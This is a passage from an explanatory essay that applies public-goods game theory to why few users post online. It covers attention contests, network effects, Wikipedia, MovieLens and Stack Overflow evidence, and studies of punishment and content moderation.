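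The estimates of people's privacy costs don't provide an independent check either, because Griffin and colleagues assume that users are in equilibrium and calculate the cost that would make each of them indifferent between disclosing and not. Many of the estimates for 14 frequent commenters were near 4.8. People with higher estimated costs disclosed slightly less often, as the theory predicts, but the relationship could easily be chance (p = 0.22), and Griffin and colleagues call this part a pilot study.

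Diminishing returns are a plausible reason why some users post and others only read, and they probably apply to posts such as product reviews as well as to disclosure. But this dataset doesn't establish that they are the reason, and it includes no one who read the articles without commenting.

### Competing for attention

In the games so far, one user's post does no harm to another's. If people post to be read, however, their posts compete for readers' limited time. Ghosh and McAfee (2012) model this as a contest in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*. People who could answer a question, say on a programming forum, each decide whether to post and how much effort to put in. The site ranks the answers by quality, and higher-ranked answers get more attention. Even the worst possible answer takes some effort, because its author has to read and understand the question.

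Suppose ten people could answer, only the top answer gets read, being read is worth 10, and the laziest possible answer costs 1. If nobody else were going to answer, a lazy answer would earn 9. If everybody else were going to answer, it would lose 1. In the equilibrium that Ghosh and McAfee construct, each person posts with some probability p. A lazy answer reaches the top only if the other nine people stay out, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁹. People are indifferent between posting it and staying out when

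10 × (1 − p)⁹ = 1

which gives p = 23%, or 2.3 answers on average. Those who post vary their effort at random, up to a level that costs 10, and every level earns zero on average once the cost is paid.

With a hundred potential answerers instead of ten, p falls to 2.3%, and with a thousand it falls to 0.23%. The average number of answers stays at about 2.3. Only a tiny minority of a large crowd posts, even if nobody is unusually generous or selfish.

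More generally, everyone posts if and only if the attention that goes to the last position is worth at least the effort of making the worst possible post. Otherwise, giving attention to lower positions brings in some of the people who would stay out. In the example, giving the second answer attention worth 5 raises each of the ten people's probability of posting from 23% to 32%. Ghosh and McAfee prove that the quality of answers, even the best one, also improves if the site gives every position except the last as much attention as it can. Hiding all but the best answer discourages people from answering at all.

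People stay out of this contest because another post would, on average, not be worth its author's trouble. They aren't free riders, since the model gives them nothing to read. The public-goods game predicts only too few posts, but a site can have too many or too few depending on how it distributes attention. Ghosh notes in a survey of this research, *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, that people who want exposure will flood a site with poor material if attention doesn't depend on quality, and that many other sites fail because too few people post.

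All users in Ghosh and McAfee's model have the same ability, so chance decides who posts. Over many questions everybody would post about equally often, unlike in Naver's comment sections. Letting ability vary fixes this. In *Incentivizing High-quality Content from Heterogeneous Users*, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2014) study a site that splits a fixed reward equally among the best K posts. Suppose each user either posts at their own level of ability or doesn't post. Only the K most able users then post if a winner's share exceeds the cost of posting, and nobody posts if the share is less than the cost. For example, if three winners split a reward of 12 and the cost is 3, each winner gets 4, so the same three people would post every time.

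This result requires users to know one another's abilities, which is plausible for a few specialists on a mathematics forum but implausible on TikTok. It also no longer holds when users can choose how good a post to write, because the K winners would cut their effort towards zero and no combination of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

But if the site instead divides the reward in proportion to quality, a silent user can be more able than one who posts. Xia and colleagues give an example with a reward of 4, a cost of 1 and three users whose abilities are 0.92, 0.34 and 0.31. The ablest user posts, and the reward is large enough for only one of the other two to post as well. In one equilibrium that is the user with ability 0.34, and in another it is the user with 0.31.

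People may also differ in how much they care about being read. *Incentive and Equilibrium of User Content Generation* (Rui and Whinston, 2009) models users who divide a limited amount of time between reading and writing. Writing brings attention, measured by the time others spend reading what the user wrote. It is rewarding when few users write and becomes less so as more join in. If 1,000 equally productive users have an hour each, and 100 write while 900 read, each writer gets nine hours of attention for one hour of work. If 500 write, each gets only one hour of attention.

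Rui and Whinston prove that in a very large community, under a condition on how users value reading time, people sort themselves completely into writers and readers. The writers are those who value attention most or produce the most per hour. Readers benefit the writers, as in Timothy Lee's argument about Wikipedia.

Rui and Whinston checked the model against about a million Twitter profiles. They assumed that the 20% of users who put a web link on their profile wanted attention, and found that these users posted more. This fits the model, but heavy Twitter users might fill in their profiles and post often for other reasons.

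Filippas and Horton (2021), in *The Production and Consumption of Social Media*, suggest that many people with mediocre posts keep posting, even if attention goes to the best posts, because they trade attention with each other. In their model, each user's posts have a quality between 0 and 1, and following someone takes time that the reader could have spent on something worth, say, 0.9. Everyone follows the users above 0.9. Users below 0.9 have no followers, so they don't post. But two users at 0.85 can agree to follow each other. Each loses 0.05 by reading the other's posts and gains a follower. If a follower is worth more than 0.05, both start posting.

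The model predicts that the weakest users will find no partners and will only read, that users in the middle will form clubs whose members follow one another, and that the best users won't join these clubs. Filippas and Horton tested this on a community of Twitter users who discuss economics. They measured quality by how often other users had added someone to a reading list, adjusted for how active the account was. The number of accounts a user followed rose with quality until fairly high on the scale, then fell sharply among the best users. Users of middling quality followed each other the most. An ordinary public-goods game doesn't explain this pattern, because nobody in it gains from having a reader. Trading attention increases the number of people who post and lowers the average quality of posts.

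### Empty platforms and busy ones

Competition makes posting less attractive as more people post. But other users can make posting more attractive by replying or by giving readers a reason to visit. This is a network effect, which means the value of using something rises with the number of people who use it.

Suppose a platform has 200 users and a poster gains 0.02 from each other person who posts. Posting costs 0.5 for 40 of the users and 5 for the other 160. If nobody posts, a lone poster would get no replies and lose 0.5, so an empty platform is a Nash equilibrium. If the 40 low-cost users all post, each gains 0.78 from the other 39, which is more than the cost. The remaining 160 would each gain only 0.80 at a cost of 5, so they only read. With the same users and payoffs, a platform where a fifth of the users post is therefore also an equilibrium.

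The outcome depends on how many people start posting. Posting is worthwhile for the easy posters only when more than 25 others post. If 20 of them start, each gets 0.38, which is too little, and they stop. If 30 start, each gets 0.58, so they continue and the remaining 10 join them.

In the linear game, a bonus works only while it lasts, because posting becomes a loss again when it ends. With network effects, a temporary bonus could have a permanent effect if it gets 30 people posting, but would have no lasting effect if it gets only 20 posting. The two accounts also give different predictions for what happens when some of a platform's regular posters leave. If users compete for attention, the departures leave more of it for the others, who should post more. If users depend on one another for replies, the others should post less, and the platform may empty. Both accounts are compatible with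 finding that 20% of users post at a given time.

Attention models also have a network effect. In Rui and Whinston's model, readers gain nothing from a site with no content, so an empty site cannot attract the readers that writers want. They show that a busy community can still recover from small disturbances.

Zhang (2025), in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, applies the same logic to two rival platforms. Users choose a platform based on how many people they expect to find there and how good they expect the posts to be. If users expect everyone to be on one platform, they join it, and the expectation comes true. Zhang cites Luca's observation that some platforms fill with excellent content while others that are just as good become "virtual ghost towns".

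An empty platform is easier to revive in Zhang's model than in the example above. The model assumes that users who care less about a platform's size write better posts. If a few of these users move to the empty platform, its posts are better on average than the big platform's, and more users like them follow. With equal advertising and a modest link between users' tastes and the quality of their posts (λ = 0.1), the model has a stable state with about 94% of users on one platform and 6% on the other. Either platform can be the large one. A platform with no users is still an equilibrium, but only because Zhang treats its quality as infinitely bad, and that equilibrium ends once a small group joins. When the platforms also choose how much advertising to show, Zhang finds that the dominant one takes the whole market.

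Every user in Zhang's model posts, so the model explains where people post but not whether they do. For a new forum the two are hard to separate, because someone who could answer a question there may already be answering it on a busier site.

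## Tests of the game on Wikipedia, film ratings and programming forums

In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China, which created a natural test of how people respond when other contributors leave. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still write for the Chinese-language edition, but they lost many of their readers and fellow editors.

### When part of the crowd disappears

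Different versions of the public-goods game make different predictions about the remaining editors. In the plain linear game, a selfish player has no reason to change how much they contribute. If contributions have diminishing returns and people care only about how good the encyclopedia is, the remaining editors should write more.

If people post to reach an audience, they should instead post less when that audience shrinks. In the earlier example, posting was worthwhile only with more than 80 readers, so a poster would stop if a block cut their audience from 100 to 50.

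Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that the unblocked editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. They think editors get social benefits from contributing, and that these benefits grow with the size of the group. They report that editors who valued social benefits more cut back more. In a web appendix, they repeat the before-and-after comparison for the same weeks of 2003 and 2004 to check for a seasonal dip. They also look separately at new articles, in case disputes over controversial ones had distorted the results.

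A fall of this size is strong evidence against the idea that people simply fill gaps. But the block removed readers and co-editors at the same time, so besides a smaller audience, the remaining editors had fewer new articles to extend, fewer mistakes to fix and fewer people to argue with. Zhang and Wang, in *Network Positions and Contributions to Online Public Goods*, used the same block to study a network in which two editors are linked if they have worked on the same article. They found that an editor's position in this network affected how much the editor contributed and to what. This would be hard to explain if only the number of readers mattered.

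The block was also a weak test of gap-filling, because it didn't remove any articles and threatened only the encyclopedia's future growth. An editor who cared about the total amount of content might have taken months to notice anything missing.

The fall also doesn't show that editors wanted recognition, because someone who writes purely to help readers also has less reason to write when many of those readers can no longer open the page. In the game's terms, the block reduced the number of people who benefit from each article, and therefore the total benefit to the group, while the effort of writing stayed the same.

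### Wikipedia editors play the game

One way to separate these motives is to see how editors behave when nobody is reading. Hergueux, Algan and colleagues (2024), in *Public Good Superstars*, put a banner on Wikipedia on 8 December 2011 and within eight hours had recruited 730 editors to play a public-goods game online. The game was the four-player worked example, but with $10 each instead of 20 tokens. The editors played once and filled in the same kind of table of conditional contributions as Fischbacher's students. Hergueux and colleagues then tracked their editing for almost nine years. (An earlier paper from the project, *Cooperation in Peer-Production Economy*, has a sample of 850 contributors. The extra 120 were probably the Wikipedia administrators whom the team recruited to play a trust game instead.)

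If editing Wikipedia is like giving to the pool, people who give more in the game should also edit more. But an anonymous game should be a poor predictor of editing if people edit because they enjoy it or want others to notice.

The editors were generous. Only about 7% gave nothing whatever the others gave, compared with the 20% to 30% that experimenters usually find. Another 9% always gave everything, 38% fully matched the others, and 47% gave more when others did but only partly matched them. Hergueux and colleagues compared the editors with 154 students who had played the same game online. Editors with no awards from other editors gave about half their money, averaged over the entries in the table. The students gave about 12 percentage points less than these editors, after adjusting for age, income and other differences.

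Over the nine years, editors who fully matched the others' contributions in the game made 58% more edits and added 96% more text than those who matched in part or gave nothing. The public-goods model predicts this when it allows for players who care about fairness as well as money.

But the link came almost entirely from casual editors. Nearly half of the sample had received a "Barnstar", an award that editors give one another for good work. They do most of the editing, with a median of 3,222 edits against 167 for everyone else. Among award-holders, people who fully matched others in the game edited no more than people who didn't.

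Interest in social image did predict how much the award-holders edited. To measure this interest, Hergueux and colleagues paid 510 people to rate how much each editor's personal page advertised the editor's skills and achievements. The researchers also checked which award-holders had moved a Barnstar to their personal page, where visitors would see it. Depending on the measure, the image-conscious award-holders made 2 to 4.5 times more edits than the others, but their text survived 26% to 34% fewer later revisions. Anyone can look up an editor's edit count, but judging quality takes work. Editors with more Barnstars had also made more edits, but not better ones. People who wanted recognition may therefore have focused on quantity.

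These are correlations, and some have other explanations. People who edit a lot have more achievements to list on their pages. Hergueux and colleagues compared editors with similar-sized pages and equal numbers of awards, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Splitting the sample by awards is also risky, because people win awards by editing. A real link between generosity and editing would be harder to detect in a group of mostly heavy editors.

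Generosity may matter more for how people work together than for how much they do. Award-holders who gave everything in the game explained more of their reversals of other people's edits. The share they left unexplained was about 9 percentage points lower, from an average of 25%. In a working paper on 1,200 open-source programmers who played similar games, Algan, Benkler and colleagues found that those with stronger social motives joined fewer projects but cooperated more intensively in them.

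The 7% who gave nothing are perhaps the hardest group to explain with the basic model. They behaved as it predicts when real money was at stake, yet they had signed up to edit an encyclopedia for free. The simplest explanation is that editing gives them something the laboratory game doesn't. But there were only about 50 of them, too few for Hergueux and colleagues to say much about their editing.

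### Telling people what others give

If people are conditional cooperators online as well as in the laboratory, a site could raise contributions just by telling users how much others contribute. In *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (2010), Chen, Harper, Konstan and Li tried this on MovieLens, a site run by University of Minnesota researchers that recommends films based on users' ratings.

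A film rating is only partly a public good, because it improves the rater's own recommendations as well as everyone else's. Correcting the site's film database is closer to the standard public-goods game, because it took users a median of 90 seconds per entry, against 9 seconds to rate a popular film, and did little for them. One user wrote "I want them to be there for me" to explain a reluctance to add films.

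In June 2005, Chen and colleagues e-mailed 398 volunteers, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. People in one group learned how many films they had rated and how this compared with the median for users who had joined at about the same time. The control group got a fact about their own ratings of comedies.

The e-mail didn't change the effort of rating a film or the benefit from it, so a selfish and well-informed player should have ignored it. Conditional cooperators below the median should have rated more films, and those above it fewer. People who saw ratings as a competition should have rated more if they were behind, but had no reason to slow down if they were ahead.

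At first sight the results fit conditional cooperation perfectly. The users with the fewest ratings, roughly the bottom third, went from 4.2 ratings a month to 26.4, an increase of 530%. The top third went from 50 to 19, a fall of 62%. Both figures are in the paper's abstract, but only the increase holds up against the control group:

| Users' past number of ratings | Change in monthly ratings, told the median | Change in monthly ratings, control group |
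|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +22.2 | −0.3 |
| Middle third | +8.7 | −9.9 |
| Top third | −31.0 | −7.5 |

The difference from the control group is unlikely to be chance for the bottom third (p = 0.01), but it could easily be chance for the top third (p = 0.41). The top third's fall also came entirely from its newest members, who rated 108 fewer films on average, while heavy raters who had been on the site longer rated as many as before or more. About 15 people therefore account for the 62% figure. New members probably rate many films when they join and then slow down, whatever e-mails they get.

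The experiment gives good evidence that low contributors rate more films after learning the median number of ratings, but hardly any that high contributors rate fewer. This is better for a site than the laboratory results, where people adjust their giving both up and down to match others, and giving declines overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that competitiveness explains the difference. Low raters who described themselves as competitive in a later survey increased their number of ratings the most.

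Another explanation would make the result less relevant to public goods. The site had always told users that rating more films would bring them better recommendations. Users who learned that they had rated far fewer films than others might conclude that their own recommendations could be much better, and rate more films for purely selfish reasons.

The remaining group of volunteers provides some evidence on this. Each received a score comparing how much they got out of MovieLens with the average, and suggestions for raising their own score or other people's. Those who scored above average made 94% of the group's additions and corrections to the database, the dull task that mainly benefits others. Everyone in the group saw the same suggestions, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. But Chen and colleagues couldn't assign the scores at random, and people who get a lot out of a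 site may be more willing to help anyway.

The volunteers were also unusually active, having rated an average of 495 films each, compared with 113 for all MovieLens users. The results cover only the month after the e-mail. Chen and colleagues say their findings are about getting more contributions from active users, not about turning silent users into contributors.

### Who sees whose contributions

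On most social media, people see what the accounts they follow have posted rather than a median, so the effects of matching could depend on who follows whom. If your friends all know one another, you might all encourage each other to keep contributing. The simulations of the Lurker Game suggested that the pattern of links matters a great deal.

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, looked for such effects in 113 online games with people from Mechanical Turk. In the network games, 24 players each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to give. Each point given returned 0.4 points to the giver and added 0.4 to each neighbour's total, so giving nothing was the selfish choice on any network. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had given.

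The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, to links drawn at random. In 23 games with only human players, giving declined in much the same way on all five, with no significant difference between networks in any round (the smallest p-value was 0.17). With only three to eight games per network, Suri and Watts could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as in the simulations.

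To find out why, the researchers had a computer play four of the 24 positions, spread out so that nearly every human had a computer-controlled neighbour. The humans gave more than usual when the computer always gave 10, and less when it always gave 0. People therefore matched stingy neighbours as readily as generous ones. A close-knit group makes its members more alike, which can raise or lower contributions depending on how generous the members are at the start.

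Generosity also did not spread. In another 20 games, Suri and Watts put the four generous computer players in two adjacent pairs, so that some humans had two of them as neighbours and others were two steps away. The humans two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in the all-human games. Those with two generous neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts think a player surrounded by generous people starts to feel that free riding is safe.

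These results suggest that a platform paying a few users to post, in the hope that others will join in, should spread those users across the network. In four of the five networks, four scattered players who always gave 10 raised the other twenty players' giving by more than the extra they themselves gave.

Applying these results to real platforms takes some caution. The players came from a panel of 152 people, some of whom played dozens of times, although experienced players gave about as much as new ones. Everyone had exactly five neighbours, so the games can't test the Lurker Game's most striking result, that a few very well-connected users make posting much easier to sustain. Players could also see when a neighbour gave nothing, whereas a social media feed shows only those who post, so not contributing may be less contagious online than it was in these games.

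### When people can get answers elsewhere

Monthly questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The number was already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving people another way to get answers. The decline then became much faster, with annual questions falling from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop, according to a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues cited in *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026). That study is too old to show whether those communities have declined since.

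In the simplest version of the game, posters get nothing back, so a chatbot shouldn't change their decision. But people who ask programming questions mostly want an answer, which is a private return, and ChatGPT gives them one without the wait. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Sharma and Li found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. People seem to have stopped asking mainly where the chatbot was a good substitute. Much of Stack Overflow's public archive may therefore have been a by-product of people seeking help for themselves, which they did in public only as long as that was the best way to get it. If people go to Reddit partly for the company, a chatbot replaces less of what they get from posting there. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the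 sites differ in other ways, including Stack Overflow's reputation for hostile moderation. The counts also leave out answers, which are closer than questions to contributions in the game.

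## Punishment, and why silent users are hard to punish

A site that is short of contributions could try to punish users for staying silent. In the laboratory, letting players fine free riders is one of the most reliable ways to raise contributions. On a platform, though, most penalties can affect only people who have posted, because a silent user has no comment to vote down or remove.

### Fines that players impose on each other

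Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the four-player game. After everyone has decided how much to give, the players see what each of the others gave and can spend tokens on punishment points. Each point takes away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points that a player assigns to someone cost one token each, but later points cost more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

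Suppose three players give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider has 44 tokens, but would have had 32 by giving everything. If each contributor then spends just one token to assign the free rider one punishment point, the free rider loses 30% and ends with 30.8, so giving everything becomes the better choice.

But a selfish player would not spend a token to punish someone. In the last round, punishing can't influence anyone's later behaviour, so nobody punishes and nobody gives. Players who foresee this have no reason to punish in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If all players are selfish and know that the others are too, the equilibrium is the same as without punishment.

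Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students in early 1996. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, and others met a new group every round. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other players in random order, so nobody could build a reputation. These were the average contributions, out of 20:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
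|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Giving also jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, before anyone had paid a fine, so people expected others to punish.

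In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a player in a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of that round's earnings. Players also punished free riders in groups whose members changed, where almost all the benefit of reforming a free rider would go to strangers. Fehr and Gächter think these players punished out of anger.

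Disapproval can raise contributions even without a fine. In a later experiment of the same kind, players could assign points that showed disapproval but took no money away. Giving and earnings still rose, though by less than with real fines. A downvote on a website is similar to these points.

### Punishment that makes the group poorer

Punishment can increase giving without leaving the group better off, because it destroys tokens. In the example, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and the punishers spend 3, so the group loses 16.2. A free rider who reforms adds 12 tokens a round to the group's earnings, so the group gains overall only if the effect of the punishment lasts at least two rounds.

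In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested how punishment affects contributions and earnings. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and the price of punishing, and tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody gives and 1 means that everybody gives everything. A follow-up with more groups per combination found a smaller fall in earnings, from 0.72 to 0.68, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

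The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the follow-up, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version of the game and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best single predictor of its effect was whether the players could chat. The players were also unusually generous to begin with, so punishment had less room to help than it would in groups as stingy as Fehr and Gächter's changing groups.

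Some people also punish high contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public-goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some of those places, this "antisocial punishment" was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among the places where many students paid to punish people more generous than themselves. It lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those where groups quickly learned to cooperate.

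Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The study compared only 16 groups, so these two factors are hard to separate from other differences between the countries. Revenge is one plausible motive for antisocial punishment, since a free rider who has just lost tokens can guess that the generous players were responsible.

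A site that lets every user downvote takes the same risk, because users can vote down good answers as easily as bad ones. Downvotes on answers also can't punish people who never post any.

### Leaving the punishing to others

A second-order free rider contributes but leaves others to pay for punishment. In the example, such a player ends the round with 24 tokens, while those who punish end with 23. If one of the three contributors saves that token by not punishing, the original free rider receives only two punishment points and keeps 35.2 tokens, which is again more than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, since only the punishers pay for it but everyone gains when a free rider starts contributing.

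In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed solving this problem by also punishing people who fail to punish rule-breakers. In his simulation, 20 agents repeatedly choose whether to break a rule. Breaking it gains an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. Every other agent has some chance of seeing the violation, and a witness can give up 2 points to fine the violator 9. Agents differ in "boldness", the highest chance of being seen at which they will still break the rule, and in "vengefulness", the probability that they punish a violation they have seen. Every four rounds, the program makes extra copies of the most successful agents, removes the least successful and adds a few random changes.

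In this basic version, an agent who punishes loses 2 points and gains nothing, so vengefulness usually declines until agents can break the rule safely. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", which lets agents also punish anyone they notice seeing a violation and letting it pass. The punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the rule held every time.

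In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The rule almost always held after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

Enforcement starts to weaken when nearly everyone obeys the rule. Agents then break it only when others are very unlikely to see them, and others are equally unlikely to see a witness who does nothing. If the chance of being seen is 1%, a witness who lets the violation pass risks a fine of 9 from each of the 18 remaining agents, an expected loss of 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62. Punishing the violator would reduce the witness's payoff by 2. Forgiving agents therefore do better and spread, until so few agents punish that bold agents do better again.

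The rule lasted much longer when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from breaking it from 3 to 10, and it then held in almost all runs. With the larger gain, agents broke the rule at a higher risk of being seen, which also made it easier to catch witnesses who did nothing.

Axelrod's result also depended on enormous fines. In one round, an agent can gain 3 by breaking the rule, lose 171 in fines for it and lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the fine for not punishing and the cost of imposing it to a tenth, the rule collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller fine more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble at colleagues who kept quiet about the lateness. This quick collapse weakens Axelrod's solution more than the collapse under his own settings, which took so many generations that it may never matter to a real community.

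Platforms can avoid the problem by paying somebody to punish. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, point out that a central institution has no second-order free riders and prevents antisocial punishment, but costs money even when everyone behaves. In their model, punishment works poorly if people often make mistakes, because some free riders always remain and the fines never stop, which almost always leaves the group poorer. A forum that relies on volunteer moderators still has second-order free riders, the members who enjoy a tidy forum but never volunteer.

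### When people can leave

Players in most laboratory games have to take part, whereas users can close their accounts. Tatsuya Sasaki's *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* models how the option not to take part changes the effect of penalties. In the model, an institution sets a total fine that depends on the number of participants and divides it among the free riders.

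Suppose each player in a group of five can give 1, and those who don't give split a total fine of 2 equally. If four people give, the fifth would save 1 by not giving but pay the whole fine, so giving is better. If nobody gives, each player pays only 0.4, and it isn't worth giving 1 to avoid that. Everyone giving and nobody giving are therefore both stable. In a large population that forms random groups of five, giving spreads if more than about 64% of people already give, and otherwise it dies out.

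Now let people stay out and receive 0. Without a fine, this produces the cycle described earlier, in which free riders give way to people who stay out, then to contributors, then to free riders again. The fine can stop the cycle at the contributors, because once everyone gives, a lone free rider earns less than they do. Sasaki proves that whenever a fine makes both outcomes stable in the compulsory game, the option to stay out leads the population to full giving from any starting point. (The option helps much less when the institution uses rewards.)

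Joining is optional in this model, as it is on a platform. People who stay out get nothing, so they correspond to people who have left the platform. Lurkers correspond to the model's free riders because they go on reading without posting. The population reaches full giving only because the institution can fine free riders.

Some evidence suggests that people will choose a system with sanctions over one without. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, describe an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which participants could switch between the two. Over time, almost all of them came to prefer the system with sanctions, where both giving and earnings were higher.

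### What a platform can take from a silent user

In the laboratory, every player starts with tokens that a fine can take away. A user who has never posted usually has no points or reputation to lose and would probably leave rather than pay a monetary fine, so the main thing the platform can take away is access.

Threatening to take away access to the site can be very effective. In Toriumi and colleagues' game with 20 users, someone who posts along with everyone else gets 27.5, and someone who only reads the other 19 posts gets 28.5. If the site shuts out anyone who doesn't post, the non-poster gets 0 and posting is clearly better. Private file-sharing sites have long used a similar rule. Members must upload a certain amount relative to what they download, and those who fall too far behind lose the right to download.

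Such a rule turns the public good into a club good and wastes some of its value. Suppose that 15 of the 20 users enjoy posting enough to do it anyway, while the other five would each lose 30 by posting, perhaps because they know little about the subject. Those five leave under the rule, because even if all 19 other users posted, the posts would be worth only 28.5 to each of them. Each of the five loses access to 15 posts, worth 22.5 in total, and nobody else gains, because their reading took nothing from anyone. If the 15 posters like having an audience, they lose too. The rule makes sense only where people would otherwise post far too little.

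*Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) analyses a milder form of exclusion. In each period of the model, every member asks one other member for help, such as expert advice or a file, and receives one request. Each member has a reputation score. A member who refuses a request that the rules require them to grant drops to the lowest score, then climbs back one step per period by following the rules. Others can refuse to help members with low scores.

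For example, suppose that help is worth 3 to the person who gets it, that the helper gives up 1, and that a member who refuses to help gets no help in the next period. Refusing saves 1 now and loses 3 in the next period, so members who expect to stay will help. Mistakes weaken this incentive. If one report in ten is wrong, helping lowers the chance of a bad score from 90% to 10%, so it is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. That is still more than the 1 the helper gives up, but at any time about a tenth of the members who always help get no help themselves.

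New members in the basic scheme start with the best score, so anyone with a bad score can escape it by opening a new account. Zhang and colleagues call this whitewashing and look for rules that make it pointless. Starting newcomers with the worst score would make it pointless, but it would also turn away honest newcomers, whom a young site needs.

A more basic limitation is that members of this community refuse specific requests from specific people. On an open forum, a question goes to everyone, so no individual has refused to answer it. To punish silence, the forum would have to demand a certain number of answers from each member, including those who had nothing useful to say.

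### Punishing harmful posts

Most of the penalties that platforms use target harmful posts. The basic public-goods game leaves out harmful posts, since its players can only give or not give. Axelrod's game is closer, because its agents do harm when they break a rule. Agents who obey leave everyone's payoff unchanged, so a user who never posted would count as fully compliant.

Penalties for harmful posts can create lurkers, especially when moderators make mistakes. Suppose we add insulting posts to the game as a third choice. Silence is worth 0 to a user, a useful post is worth 0.2 because the user's enjoyment of writing slightly outweighs the effort, and an insult is worth 1, so the user posts insults. If moderators catch every insult and impose a penalty worth 3, an insult is worth −2 and the user writes useful posts instead. But a user who doesn't enjoy writing useful posts goes silent.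 If moderators also wrongly impose that penalty on a tenth of useful posts, a useful post is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, and the first user goes silent too.

The first large study of downvotes suggested that they can also make people's behavior worse. In 2014, Justin Cheng and colleagues compared people who had written comments of similar quality on news sites but had received different votes. Those whose comments were voted down went on to write more comments, wrote worse ones, and downvoted other people more often. But the groups may have differed in ways that the text of their comments didn't reveal. If the downvotes caused these changes, they annoyed people without deterring them.

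Cheng later joined Meta and took part in a much larger study of a harsher penalty. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) covers 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one score, the software hid the comment from readers unless they chose to see all comments. Above a higher score, it usually deleted the comment and warned its author. Comments just above and just below the higher score are nearly alike, so if their authors behaved differently afterward, deletion is probably the cause.

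For people with no recent violations, deletion had these effects:

| Days after the deletion | Change in number of comments and posts | Change in number hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (could be chance) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (could be chance) | −0.19 |

People just below the line wrote an average of 13 comments in the following week and had 0.23 of them hidden or deleted. Deletion therefore cut their activity by about a third and their rule-breaking by about half. Writing less explains only part of the fall in rule-breaking.

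Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters people from breaking the rules but not, in the long run, from commenting. Their evidence is good for rule-breaking but weaker for commenting. The 28-day estimate is compatible with anything from 10 fewer comments to 6 more, so a lasting loss as large as the first week's is still possible.

People with a recent violation received a one-day suspension in addition to the deletion. They also had 0.28 fewer hidden or deleted comments in the four weeks after the suspension ended. As Pedrazzini and colleagues describe, small penalties that grow with each offence are among the features that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that successfully managed shared land and other resources. The Facebook study can't show whether the escalation itself helped, because everyone whose comment was deleted a second time faced it.

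In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deletion also led to about 13 fewer later comments, where 28 would have been typical, and about one fewer that Facebook hid or deleted. Over half of the missing comments would have come from other people. They received no warning and saw no sign of the deletion, so the threat of punishment can't explain their silence. More likely, they had nothing to get angry about or reply to. The loss is small if the missing comments would mostly have been a quarrel, but nobody measured their value.

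Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or on the thread. Hiding is a weak punishment because readers can still find the comment and its author may not notice. But the study measured each penalty only at the score where Facebook starts to apply it, and hiding worse comments might have a larger effect. The effect of deletion may also be larger than it appears, because the study compared deleted comments with ones that fell just short of deletion, which Facebook hides.

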